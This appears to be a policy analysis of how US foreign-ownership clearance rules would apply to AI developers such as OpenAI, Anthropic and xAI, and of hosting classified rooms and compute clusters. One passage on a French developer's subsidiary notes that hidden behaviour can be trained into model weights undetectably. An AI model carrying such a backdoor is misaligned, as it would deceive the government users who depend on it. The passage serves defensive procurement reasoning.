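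Friendly relations with the foreign owner's country do not meet the third condition. DCSA can make an exception in extraordinary circumstances if there is a compelling need and the contracting agency confirms that access is essential.

Key managers other than the security officer may be citizens of the country the foreign influence comes from, if that country provides security assurances about them. A French-owned AI developer in the United States could therefore keep a French chief executive, whose citizenship would ordinarily prevent the company from getting a clearance. According to Burd and colleagues, the Department of Defense proposed in December 2023 to state explicitly that this exception covers the senior management official and the insider threat official.

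The access covers only one closely defined contract, agreement or circumstance, and DCSA will confirm it only to the agency or foreign government that requested it. The limits apply to all employees, including US citizens with high personal clearances. DCSA ends the arrangement when the company no longer needs the information.

The Department of Defense manual describes four versions. Three are for joint ventures in cooperative arms programs, foreign-owned freight companies, and US subsidiaries that work with their parent government's secrets. The fourth is the most likely to fit an AI developer, but it requires a senior contracting official to explain the compelling need and certify in writing that the agency accepts the risk of leaving the foreign influence unmitigated. Few officials are likely to want to sign that if the developer could instead adopt a board resolution or a security control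 agreement.

A company cannot get limited eligibility for work that requires proscribed information if a foreign government has ownership or control over it. Without this restriction, a state-owned developer that refused to give up any control could seek access to sensitive intelligence on easier terms than one that had accepted a special security agreement. The rule sets no ownership threshold, but a developer with only a small passive state investor should rarely need limited eligibility, because a board resolution would normally be enough. A developer that a foreign state controls could still seek limited eligibility for Secret work outside the proscribed categories.

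## How the rules would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and their investors

No foreign investor is publicly known to control OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Based on public information, the foreign stakes in these companies would probably require nothing stricter than a board resolution. Foreign data centers, customers and suppliers could complicate a clearance more than those stakes, and so could the citizenship of the people who choose the directors.

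Most of this section is inference, because the companies' SF 328 answers are confidential, their shareholder agreements are mostly unpublished, and DCSA could know of side letters that would change the result.

### Who the foreign shareholders are

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its backers include state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026), but only one, Singapore's GIC, has a published stake. GIC led a funding round in February and co-led another in May (GIC, 2026). GIC's May announcement also listed Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, and MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, as significant participants. *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a French summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds and held about 1% after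 the stock offering.

Foreign companies also own shares in Anthropic. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was one of seven buyers in a $26 billion private sale of nonvoting stock. Google, AMD and Broadcom paid about $13.5 billion of that. The other four buyers paid about $12.5 billion, or roughly 0.8% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and TSMC Partners bought only part of that share. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix also took part in Anthropic's funding, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment site Augment.

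When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. In December 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank said it held about 11%. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion and said it expected its stake to rise to about 13%.

xAI's investors now own shares in a rocket company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the takeover of xAI to February 2, 2026. Shortly before that, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, put $3 billion into xAI. The merger reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so Humain's investment would have amounted to about a quarter of one percent of it.

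| Company | Foreign investor | Published or estimated stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | About 1%, November 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar's state fund | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | November 2026 purchase, estimated at under 1% | None on general matters |
| Anthropic | Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
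| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11%, December 2025; about 13% expected | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| SpaceX | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Estimated at 0.25%, February 2026 | Presumably ordinary Class A |
| SpaceX | MGX and Qatar's state fund, through xAI | Undisclosed | Presumably ordinary Class A |

None of these investors is publicly known to have a board seat. Observer rights are harder to rule out because private companies rarely disclose them.

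### Anthropic

Anthropic's charter gives its investors very little say over who runs the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Class A, the kind sold to the public, carries one vote per share. Class N carries the same economic rights and no votes except where the law requires them, and its holders are mainly strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry only voting rights:

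- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class E belongs to employees, who can vote only on certain limited matters.

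The board has seven directors. As Zinner explains, the trust elects four and the general vote elects three. The founders alone have a majority of the general vote.

GIC's voting power is therefore tiny. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the stock in nonvoting shares, so Class A makes up at most 72%. If all of GIC's 1% is Class A, its part of the general vote is about

(1% ÷ 72%) × 49.9% = 0.7%.

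The true figure would be slightly higher, since other companies also hold nonvoting stock. It would still not elect anyone.

Anthropic might be able to answer "no" to question 1 of the SF 328, which covers foreign ownership. GIC alone holds well below 5% of Class A. Holdings by investors from the same country are added together on the form, so Temasek's stake counts as well, but Temasek would need roughly another 2.6% of the company to bring the two funds to 5% of the class. That would be worth about $39 billion at the offering price, and a holding that large seems unlikely. The Gulf stakes are too poorly documented for a similar estimate.

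Anthropic would almost certainly answer "yes" to other questions, because it has subsidiaries abroad, foreign managers and many foreign customers. This is not unusual for a large technology company.

If DCSA decided that the foreign shareholders had any relevant power at all, a board resolution would probably be enough.

DCSA may be more interested in **the trust and the founders' company** than in GIC, because foreign influence over the choice of even one director can count as FOCI. The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and according to Zinner the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. A trustee who was not a US citizen would help choose four of the seven directors, so appointing one could create a FOCI problem for Anthropic even if it sold no shares abroad.

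The founders' company holds a majority of the general vote, so DCSA might well treat it as a parent and decide separately whether to clear it or exclude it from classified information. If one of its seven members were not a US citizen, officials would want to know how the members make decisions and whether one member could block the others.

Control of Anthropic may also shift over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. A mitigation plan written around the founders would then need revising.

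The simplest precaution would be a rule that only US citizens may serve as trustees or vote in the founders' company. A promise to recuse on classified matters would be weaker, because both bodies' main power is to choose directors, which isn't itself a classified matter.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has a much larger foreign shareholder, SoftBank, whose stake of 11% or 13% would by itself require OpenAI to answer "yes" to question 1. Any power SoftBank had to choose a director would matter next, but on the published terms its stake does not give it a board seat. Under the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's foundation appoints all the directors of the operating company and can remove them, though it holds only about a quarter of the shares.

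That puts OpenAI close to DCSA's example for a board resolution, the British investor with 10% of the votes and no power to appoint anyone. But SoftBank is also one of the main backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, and said in February 2025 that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group of companies. That spending would exceed the SF 328's 5% threshold for a single foreign customer in any year in which OpenAI's revenue is below $60 billion.

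SoftBank is an investor in OpenAI and a large customer, and it helps pay for the company's computers, so it has several ways to influence OpenAI. DCSA might therefore prefer the stricter special board resolution, with a plan for handling SoftBank's requests. If an unpublished agreement entitled SoftBank to a board seat, OpenAI would need a security control agreement and at least one outside director.

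OpenAI couldn't fill an outside director position with someone already on its board, because new outside directors must have had no prior involvement with the company. This would exclude Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who joined the board in 2024.

DCSA would look at who sits on the foundation's board and how they were chosen, as it would with Anthropic's trust. MGX's stake would matter less than SoftBank's unless it turned out to be large or to carry special rights. DCSA would still have to consider it because MGX's money comes from a foreign state.

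### xAI within SpaceX

SpaceX is the clearest case, because Elon Musk, a US citizen, controls it. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for each Class A share, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. According to the prospectus text that PolicyRisk reproduces, Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes after the stock offering.

The same text gives the number of shares Musk holds in each class, which is enough to estimate a foreign fund's voting power. Class A comes to about 7.4 billion shares, or 56% of the total, but carries only about 11% of the votes. A fund with 3% of all SpaceX's shares, all of them Class A, would hold about 5.3% of that class and 0.6% of the votes. SpaceX would have to report the holding on the SF 328, even though the fund would have too few votes to affect the outcome of any election.

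A board resolution should be enough for a holder like that. Humain's estimated 0.25% stake might not require one if it came without special rights.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI, also has a record with the government that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch program, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). It presumably holds a facility clearance for that work, so it would have had to report the merger and any material change in its foreign ties that resulted.

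If xAI remains a separate legal entity, it needs its own clearance, and DCSA would look at xAI's contracts and managers as well as SpaceX's shareholders. The subsidiary could face closer scrutiny than the rocket business does because it has many non-citizen researchers and a partner in Saudi Arabia.

Even with Musk in control, officials could ask about his foreign lenders and business partners. A foreign creditor with a claim on a large block of Class B shares might concern them more than all the foreign holders of Class A shares.

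### Data centers, loans and customers

All three companies have important foreign ties that don't involve share ownership. OpenAI and the Emirati AI company G42 announced a large data center project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and xAI and Humain announced one in Saudi Arabia that November. OpenAI and xAI would report these projects under question 5 of the SF 328, which covers agreements with foreign persons.

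A host government has power over a data center regardless of who owns it under the contract. The government issues permits, controls the power grid and can send in police. If a developer keeps copies of its model weights there, it also has to trust the local staff. But the developer could keep its classified information and work in the United States.

The remaining danger is that a developer could become dependent on computing power in a foreign country. Suppose a developer gets 30% of its computing power from one Gulf site and its customers rely on that capacity. The host government then threatens to delay the site's next expansion unless the developer drops a project for US Central Command. The developer would have to choose between its military customer and a large part of its business. If the site supplied only 3%, the developer could refuse without losing much business.

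DCSA could ask the developer to show that it could operate without the foreign site, to reserve domestic computers for classified work, or to change the contract. These remedies may be expensive because spare computing capacity is scarce.

Humain is both a shareholder and a data center partner, and so is SoftBank through Stargate. The company should tell DCSA about both relationships together, because a small stake can look harmless if DCSA doesn't know that the shareholder also owns the data center.

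Anthropic's suppliers show a similar overlap, though most are American. Zinner reports that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but adds that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them as pressure. If a supplier were foreign, these rights would matter in a FOCI review even if no one had used them.

### What changes once the shares are public

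A private company usually knows its shareholders because it has to approve most new ones, but its shares can still change hands. In 2024, the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, according to Augment. A company owned by Abu Dhabi bought more than half of those shares.

Once a developer's shares are listed on a stock exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Brokers normally hold their clients' shares in "street name" (under the broker's name rather than the client's), so a listed developer will ordinarily have to give details of those shares on the SF 328.

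Securities law helps identify large holders. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares must file a public report, and big investment managers must report many of their US holdings every quarter. A foreign state that splits its purchases among several managers or stays below 5% is harder to identify. In Anthropic's case, 5% of Class A would be at most about 3.6% of the company, worth some $54 billion at the offering price, so a fund could hold a very valuable stake without announcing it.

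The public reports for 5% holders don't cover nonvoting classes. That matters at Anthropic because its nonvoting Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold part of its 14.6% to a foreign state fund, the fund would hold voting shares, and a board resolution that described the stock as nonvoting would be out of date on the day of the sale.

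Being publicly traded also helps the company because it no longer has to grant a fund special rights to raise money. Most buyers on the stock exchange accept the standard terms. Under Anthropic's charter, even a large foreign purchase on the open market could not change the board. Developers without such a charter would have more reason to watch who is buying their shares.

### A 3% nonvoting stake held by a foreign state

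Suppose a foreign sovereign wealth fund buys 3% of a Delaware AI developer in a new class of nonvoting shares. That class makes up a tenth of all the developer's stock. The fund gets the annual accounts but has no board seat, observer or veto. A defense agency then sponsors the developer for a Top Secret clearance.

The developer must answer "yes" to question 1 because the fund owns 30% of the class. It must also answer "yes" to question 5 because the investment agreement is a contract with a foreign person. It can answer "no" to question 4, which covers power over directors and decisions.

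DCSA would then ask what the fund could do with its shares. Delaware law normally lets even a nonvoting class vote on charter changes that would damage its rights, but the fund could not use that vote to expose secrets or interfere with a military project. Officials could reasonably find that the developer is not under FOCI. More cautious officials might ask for a board resolution because the owner is a government.

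Either way, the developer could receive Top Secret information without a national interest determination. The federal ban on companies controlled by foreign governments would not apply, since the fund can't choose any officers or directors. The developer would most likely receive a clearance with a short resolution and an annual certificate.

The case could become harder if, two years later, the fund offers to join another round on the condition that the developer's chief scientist brief it every quarter on forthcoming models. The fund's stake would stay at 3%, but it would now regularly receive information about the technology. The developer should report the new arrangement to DCSA and limit the briefings to what any large investor could hear. If the scientist also works on the classified project, someone else should give the briefings.

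If the foreign state had a record of spying on American AI companies, officials could demand more protection or refuse a clearance, even though the shares carried no votes.

### An 11% corporate stake with a board seat

In the second case, a Japanese telecommunications group owns 11% of a developer and may appoint one of its nine directors, but has no veto. The group also accounts for 8% of the developer's revenue.

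This time the developer answers "yes" to almost every question on the SF 328. It must report the investor's stake, the right to a board seat, the director's nationality and job at the group, and the sales contract. A board resolution is not enough, because the investor is entitled to a seat. But one director in nine does not give the investor control, so the standard remedy is a security control agreement.

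The group keeps its director, who may vote on the budget and the choice of chief executive but may not see classified information. The developer adds an outside director, bringing the board to ten members, and forms a government security committee from the new director and the cleared officers who sit on the board. The developer also writes a technology control plan and explains how it will separate its networks from the group's. Because the group is a customer, DCSA will probably also ask for a plan covering its business with the developer.

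The developer can then receive Top Secret information without a national interest determination. The main costs are the director, the plans and the wait.

If the group gave up its right to appoint a director and kept its shares, a board resolution might be enough, so it is worth asking whether the group needs the seat. Giving it up seems reasonable for an investor that mainly wants a financial return. A telecommunications group that wants to build its own products on the developer's models would probably refuse, and DCSA could use its reasons to help judge how passive it is.

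The sales contract would need a long notice period. Otherwise the group could threaten to cancel 8% of the developer's revenue at short notice to influence decisions on which its single director would be outvoted.

### A US subsidiary of a foreign developer

The third case is a French AI developer that sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Virginia to sell to the Pentagon. Unlike its parent, the subsidiary meets the rules on incorporation and location, but it is under full foreign control.

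The least restrictive instrument available is a special security agreement. Under one, and with a US citizen as chief executive, the subsidiary could do Secret work outside the proscribed categories.

For Top Secret work, the company would also need a national interest determination, and the contracting agency would have to explain why it wanted this model when it could buy one from an American company. The exemption for close allies would not help, because it does not cover France.

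The parent could avoid the determination by accepting a proxy agreement. But the subsidiary would then have to be able to stay in business without the parent, which built the model the subsidiary sells. Suppose the parent trains a new version in Paris every four months and sends it to Virginia. Without these updates, the subsidiary would have an aging product within a year.

For a proxy agreement to be credible, the subsidiary would probably need a permanent license, its own copy of the weights, its own computers, and engineers who can adapt and repair the model without help from the parent company in Paris. This would cost far more than a sales office.

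A developer can train hidden behavior into a model, and inspecting the weights does not reliably reveal it. Voting rules for the subsidiary's board would not protect the Pentagon against a flaw that someone put in the model before delivery. The contracting agency would have to test each version, and might insist on keeping one it had already tested.

Information also must not flow from the subsidiary to its parent. If the subsidiary trained the model further on classified data, it could not send the new weights to the parent, even to have a fault fixed. The French engineers who know the model best could work only on the unclassified version.

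The most likely route begins with Secret work under a special security agreement, for an agency with a particular reason to want the French model. The subsidiary could later seek a determination for a specific contract. It might find it cheaper to supply the model to an American contractor that already has a clearance than to get its own.

### Whether state money buys influence that the form misses

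Critics of Gulf and other state investment argue that the SF 328 wrongly focuses on votes, vetoes and contracts, when an investor's real hold over a company may be the money it has yet to invest. A chief executive who hopes for another $5 billion next year has a reason to take the fund's calls, avoid projects it dislikes and reconsider a data center in its country's capital, even without a written agreement.

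The best evidence for this view comes from an internal memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Wired published in July 2025. Amodei defended seeking money from Gulf investors but acknowledged that the implied promise of more money in later rounds could give them some soft power. He argued that Anthropic should accept purely financial investments and hold firm if the investors asked for more.

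The investors do not always describe themselves as passive either. Chong (2026) reported in *'IPO and beyond'* that GIC, a Singaporean fund, said its partnership with Anthropic went beyond financial backing. That may mean little more than introductions to customers, and GIC has no public record of trying to steer the company. MGX is a more awkward example because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Such a fund would struggle to show that its government's security interests play no part in its decisions.

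Complicated ownership can also hide who is investing. In March 2025, ProPublica reported, based on court testimony, that SpaceX had allowed Chinese investors to buy stakes through offshore entities. The report suggested that foreign money can reach a major national security contractor by routes the public cannot see, though it did not show that the investors had obtained secrets or influenced SpaceX.

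Defenders of these investments reply that passive foreign stakes are common in companies that do classified work. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns more than 1% of both Microsoft and Amazon, which run cloud services for classified data, and few people think Norway directs either company. Even GAO's critical 2005 review gave no example of a foreign owner obtaining secrets. They argue that the government would lose suppliers for little added security if it treated every state fund as a threat.

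The reply is right about stakes like Norway's, but two investors can each hold 1% on identical terms and pose quite different risks. Norway's fund owns small pieces of thousands of companies, and Microsoft does not need its money. A startup that spends more than it earns may depend heavily on one state fund's money, and that fund may want something specific in return, such as chips, data centers or early access to models.

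By that standard, Anthropic's listing has probably weakened any one investor's influence over the company. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, according to Zinner, and GIC's investment over three rounds totaled less than 4% of that. But Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and it may have to raise money again. If it can't raise that money on the stock market, the state funds will be among the few investors able to provide it.

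The catch-all question on the SF 328 and the eighth FOCI factor allow officials to consider soft influence, but evidence of it is hard to get. A company can answer every question honestly and still be reluctant to upset an investor, and a board resolution does not place an outsider in the company's meetings who could notice that reluctance.

DCSA could get better evidence by asking the company to log state investors' requests for technical briefings, meetings with researchers, computing projects or policy changes, along with the company's answers. A cleared officer would review the log before the board signed its yearly certificate. The standard resolution does not require this, though a quality management plan could. The log would not capture cases where a chief executive does what an investor wants without being asked.

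## Whether a foreign-invested AI company could host classified rooms and computers

A cleared AI company with passive foreign investors could host classified rooms and computers in the United States if a government contract called for them. DCSA would have addressed any concerns about the investors before clearing the company. The company's main problems would be the cost, the wait for approval and the number of its researchers who are not US citizens. A company under foreign control would face extra limits on what classified material it could keep and who could share its building.

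Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared company may keep classified material only to meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government. A developer must therefore have such a need before it can get storage approval. DCSA's *Facility Security Officer's Guide for Completing the Open Storage Approval Checklist* (2022) tells companies to enter the prime contract number, but the number alone does not justify the space, so they must also explain why they need it.

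The table compares four things a developer might want to host.

| Arrangement | Government need | Construction | Who approves it | Guards and alarms | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room, where officials bring documents and take them away | An agency willing to hold the session there | Whatever the agency accepts | The agency | Whatever the agency accepts | None for paper documents |
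| Open storage area for Secret material | A contract that requires storage on site | Permanent walls, solid doors, protected ducts and windows | DCSA | Layered building security, plus regular checks or an alarm | DCSA must authorize them separately |
| SCIF | A contract that requires sensitive compartmented information | Uniform intelligence community standards, sometimes with emissions shielding | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | The accrediting official decides | Separate authorization under intelligence community rules |
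| Computing cluster that runs or trains models | A contract that requires classified computing | The same as for an open storage area or a SCIF, depending on the data | The official who approves the room and the one who authorizes the system | The same as for the room | Authorization before any classified processing |

### A room for reading documents

In the simplest arrangement, an official brings classified reports to the developer's office, cleared employees read them, and the official takes them away the same day, so the company probably doesn't need storage approval. It still needs a facility clearance, because the rules on classified visits and meetings cover only government sites and cleared contractors' facilities.

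An agency must approve the location, security arrangements and attendees for a classified meeting. If the company asks for the meeting, it has to explain what government purpose the meeting serves and why the agency can't release the information through its usual channels. A general interest in learning about hackers might not be a sufficient reason.

The larger drawback is that employees can't take their notes back to their desks, because notes on classified information are classified too. Suppose the California developer's security chief learns which internet addresses a foreign intelligence service is using. Blocking them on the company's network would mean typing them into an ordinary computer, which would be a security violation. The agency would first have to release the addresses in unclassified form.

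The most sensitive reports also can't be discussed in an ordinary conference room, even if everyone present holds the right clearance. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the governing directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires an accredited SCIF even for conversations about sensitive compartmented information.

### Keeping Secret material on site

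A developer that needs to keep a few Secret documents may need only a safe, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Storage* section requires no patrols or alarm for Secret documents in a government-approved safe or vault. Top Secret documents in a safe also need one of three protections: a check every two hours by a cleared employee, an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes, or layered security around a safe with a high-grade lock.

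An open storage area holds material that is too large for a safe or that staff use constantly, such as a rack of servers. Contractors used to call these rooms closed areas, a term the contractor rulebook still defines, but DCSA now approves them as open storage areas.

The construction standard is fairly ordinary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Open storage areas* section requires:

- walls, a floor and a ceiling that are permanently attached to each other and would show signs of a break-in;
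- solid doors, with an approved combination lock on the entrance;
- bars, grilles, sound baffles or an alarm on openings larger than 96 square inches and more than six inches across; and
- coverings on windows that people could see through, and protection against forced entry on windows within 18 feet of the ground.

An opening of 96 square inches is about the size of a sheet of office paper, so many ventilation ducts will need protection.

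For Secret material, the building around the area must have several layers of security. The company must also have a cleared employee check the area every four hours or install an alarm that someone responds to within 30 minutes. Responders must meet that time limit in 80 percent of cases. DCSA must approve the alarm before a certified company installs it. Staff at the monitoring station need Secret clearances, and their supervisor must be a US citizen. Guards who respond to alarms for an outside monitoring company need clearances only if they can get into the area or the safes.

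DCSA can't approve an area for a higher level than the company's own clearance. The government estimates that the approval form takes no more than an hour to fill out, though that can't include much of the work of assembling the floor plan and other attachments. DCSA advises companies to photograph construction details that an inspector may want to confirm later.

The form could be awkward for a startup that rents two floors of an office tower. The startup has to state who controls the building's doors, alarms and elevators, and who owns the space next door. If another company controls or owns any of these, DCSA asks whether that company has agreed to report problems. The startup may therefore need help from a landlord who has never dealt with classified work.

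### Building a SCIF

The head of an intelligence agency or military intelligence office, or an official acting for that person, must accredit a room before it can be a SCIF. DCSA's approval of the room as a storage area is not enough. A developer that has a DCSA clearance but no customer for intelligence work will therefore struggle to get a SCIF accredited.

The process should begin before anyone draws up plans. The accrediting official uses ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* to set the room's minimum security requirements. On Navy and Marine Corps projects, officials must first certify that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF could meet it, according to slides from NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command. Those slides concern military projects, but a developer should expect to explain why it can't use an existing room.

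Emissions shielding is one of the harder parts to plan. Computers and cables give off faint signals, and someone nearby with the right equipment may be able to reconstruct the data from them. The government calls both this problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. According to a presentation published by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), a government specialist makes the final decision on what shielding a project needs. The developer's architect can only guess until that specialist has reviewed the site and the design.

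Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost of larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. A 400-square-foot briefing room would cost $400,000 at $1,000 per square foot, and a 10,000-square-foot suite would cost $5 million at $500. These are rules of thumb from a consultancy and a trade magazine, so a developer should get a quote before relying on them. A leading AI company could easily afford either facility, but a startup with one small intelligence contract might not recover the money.

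There appears to be no published average for how long accreditation takes, or for how much of the delay comes from shielding. *How to Build a SCIF*, a guide by the builder Bryan Construction, gives the nearest figure. It says soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Power filters stop signals from leaking out along the electrical wiring. If the government specialist asks for filters only after the walls are up, the room could stand empty for most of a year.

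A company that waited for its facility clearance before ordering the doors could therefore spend almost two years getting both, assuming the clearance takes about nine months, as estimated earlier. It could order sooner, but it would risk owning expensive doors for a room that no agency will accredit.

MITRE found that accreditation times were "uneven and unpredictable". The standard for classified rooms may also have changed. Area Development reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was revising it in 2025 for the first time since 2010, and expected the new version to require more protection against emissions and radio signals. A developer should ask the accrediting official which version applies before paying for a design.

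An agency can waive part of the standard if its mission requires it, but a developer with several intelligence customers should try to avoid a waiver. ODNI's *ICS 705-1* requires every intelligence agency to accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without a waiver. MITRE found that agencies didn't do this consistently, and some contractors had to build redundant rooms.

### Running or training models on classified data

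Classified computers need a separate authorization, and the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the steps for getting it. The company works out how much harm a breach could do, chooses and installs security controls, tests them and sends the agency the evidence. An official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must appoint a technically competent employee to manage the system's security, monitor what its users do and inspect it at least once a year.

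The default security controls suit a document archive better than an AI model. Unless a contract says otherwise, the company starts with controls meant for a moderate risk to confidentiality and a low risk to availability and integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the data or software. But a spy who secretly altered a model's weights could mislead every officer who relied on it without reading any classified files. An agency buying an AI system should ask for stronger integrity controls in the contract.

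Updates could also cause trouble, because changes that affect security may require the agency to authorize the system again. If a developer updates its model software every week and the agency takes a month to review each change, the classified version will soon fall behind the commercial one. The developer should agree with the agency beforehand on which routine updates it can install without a new review.

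How difficult the project is depends largely on what the cluster does.

**Running a finished model** is the easiest case. The developer copies the weights from its ordinary network onto an isolated cluster, where cleared users give the model classified documents to work on. A small team can maintain the classified copy, and the researchers who built the model don't need to see the documents.

**Further training on classified data** creates new weights that may reveal some of that data, so the developer should expect to treat the weights as classified. Contractors may use classified information only for authorized government purposes, so the developer couldn't train its commercial security product on the threat reports, even if doing so would protect more customers.

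**Training a leading model from scratch** would tie up far more chips and many more specialists, possibly for months. Everyone who could see the classified data would need a clearance. The rules don't forbid this, but an agency would need a very good reason to pay for it when it could have an existing model trained further.

The room that holds the cluster must meet the standard for an open storage area or, if the data includes sensitive compartmented information, for a SCIF. This is harder in a data center than in an office because data centers have large cooling ducts and need frequent repairs. A technician who replaces a faulty chip, even at night, needs a clearance or an escort who has one. The alarm must be on whenever no cleared person is in the room.

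Government authorization would not prove that the cluster could withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argued that no existing facility could fully use the most advanced AI systems while defending them against a determined attack by such a service. Nevo proposed that the government first pay for small pilot sites that run models but don't do the initial training. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them with companies, much as it does the national laboratories.

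Nevo's essay does not survey existing classified data centers, so its claim is an expert's judgment. But the order it proposes also makes sense for foreign-invested developers. A pilot that runs models needs fewer cleared staff, and government ownership of the building would remove any question about a foreign landlord. The company operating it would still have to pass the foreign ownership review.

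### Data centers abroad

A developer can't put classified storage in its commercial data centers overseas. Classified material abroad must generally stay in facilities that the US government controls, and contractors' employees may not store it at their companies' foreign divisions. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi and xAI's in Saudi Arabia therefore can't hold classified material unless an international agreement provides otherwise or the US government takes control of part of a site.

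### Sharing a building with a foreign owner

A cleared company generally can't share an address or location with its foreign parent or the parent's affiliates. If their offices might be in the same place or close together, the company has to write a facilities location plan to help DCSA decide whether the arrangement is acceptable. DCSA may allow offices next door to each other but normally doesn't allow a shared suite. The rule makes it harder for the owner's staff to wander into the wrong room, overhear a conversation or notice which officials visit.

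This rarely affects a minority investor. A state fund that owns 3% of a developer is not its parent, nor is it an affiliate, because affiliates are companies in the same chain of control. The fund probably has no office in the developer's building. If its analysts visit once a quarter, the developer can meet them in a conference room away from the classified area.

The French AI developer's Virginia subsidiary, from the previous section, would have a harder time. Suppose the parent also owns a New York company that sells its models to American banks. The subsidiary couldn't simply give that company's sales team spare desks. Unless DCSA made an exception, it couldn't put its classified cluster in a data center that the parent runs for commercial customers. The group would have to pay for two offices and two sets of servers, and French engineers would have to help from a distance.

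If OpenAI wanted to put a classified cluster in a building that SoftBank partly owned, the ban on sharing premises with a parent would not apply, because SoftBank is a minority investor. But the storage form would show who controlled the doors and alarms, and DCSA could insist that OpenAI take control of them or choose another site.

Sharing with an American parent is much easier. If SpaceX and a separately cleared xAI subsidiary occupied the same site, they could agree in writing to share security services, if DCSA approved. That might save xAI the cost of its own guards and monitoring station.

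### Researchers who are not US citizens

Employees' citizenship is likely to restrict the leading developers more than foreign ownership does. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

That figure includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it is not the share who would be ineligible for a clearance. It is also more than three years old, and the companies don't publish their own figures. Still, it suggests that any room closed to non-citizens would exclude a substantial part of many research teams.

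The limited authorization that some non-citizens can get doesn't help much. It goes no higher than Secret, and it excludes communications security information, all intelligence information and anything the government hasn't cleared for release to the person's home country. A Canadian who runs an AI developer's security team therefore couldn't read even a Secret intelligence report about hackers.

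For threat briefings, the company can work around this. It might need five people in the room, and it can probably find five citizens who understand its network. The Canadian security chief would have to act on their advice without hearing all the reasons, which is awkward, but companies with classified contracts regularly deal with this.

Moving the main model weights into a classified cluster would be far more disruptive. If 400 employees worked directly with a developer's newest model and 150 of them were not citizens, those 150 would lose access immediately. The other 250 would need clearances, which the company could request only for people whose work on a government contract required classified access. Much of the research would stop while they waited.

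On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreign persons access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. The restriction was an export control and did not involve classified information, but a classified cluster would shut out many of the same employees for as long as it held the weights.

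A developer would normally have no legal reason to move its main model weights into classified rooms or computers. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money and data ordinarily don't qualify. If the company wants stronger protection, it can build a room to SCIF standards without seeking accreditation and decide for itself, within employment and export law, who may enter. Just Security recommends matching the depth of background checks to each person's access, with the strictest checks for the few people who could move the raw weights.

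### What each kind of company could host

The table applies to a company that has a facility clearance and a contract that requires the arrangement, with everything located in the United States.

| Arrangement | Passive foreign minority investor | Foreign control under a special security agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room for Secret documents | Possible | Possible, away from the owner's premises |
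| Open storage area for Secret material | Possible | Possible, away from the owner's premises |
| SCIF | Possible if an intelligence agency accredits it | Possible with conditions: accreditation, separate premises and usually a national interest determination |
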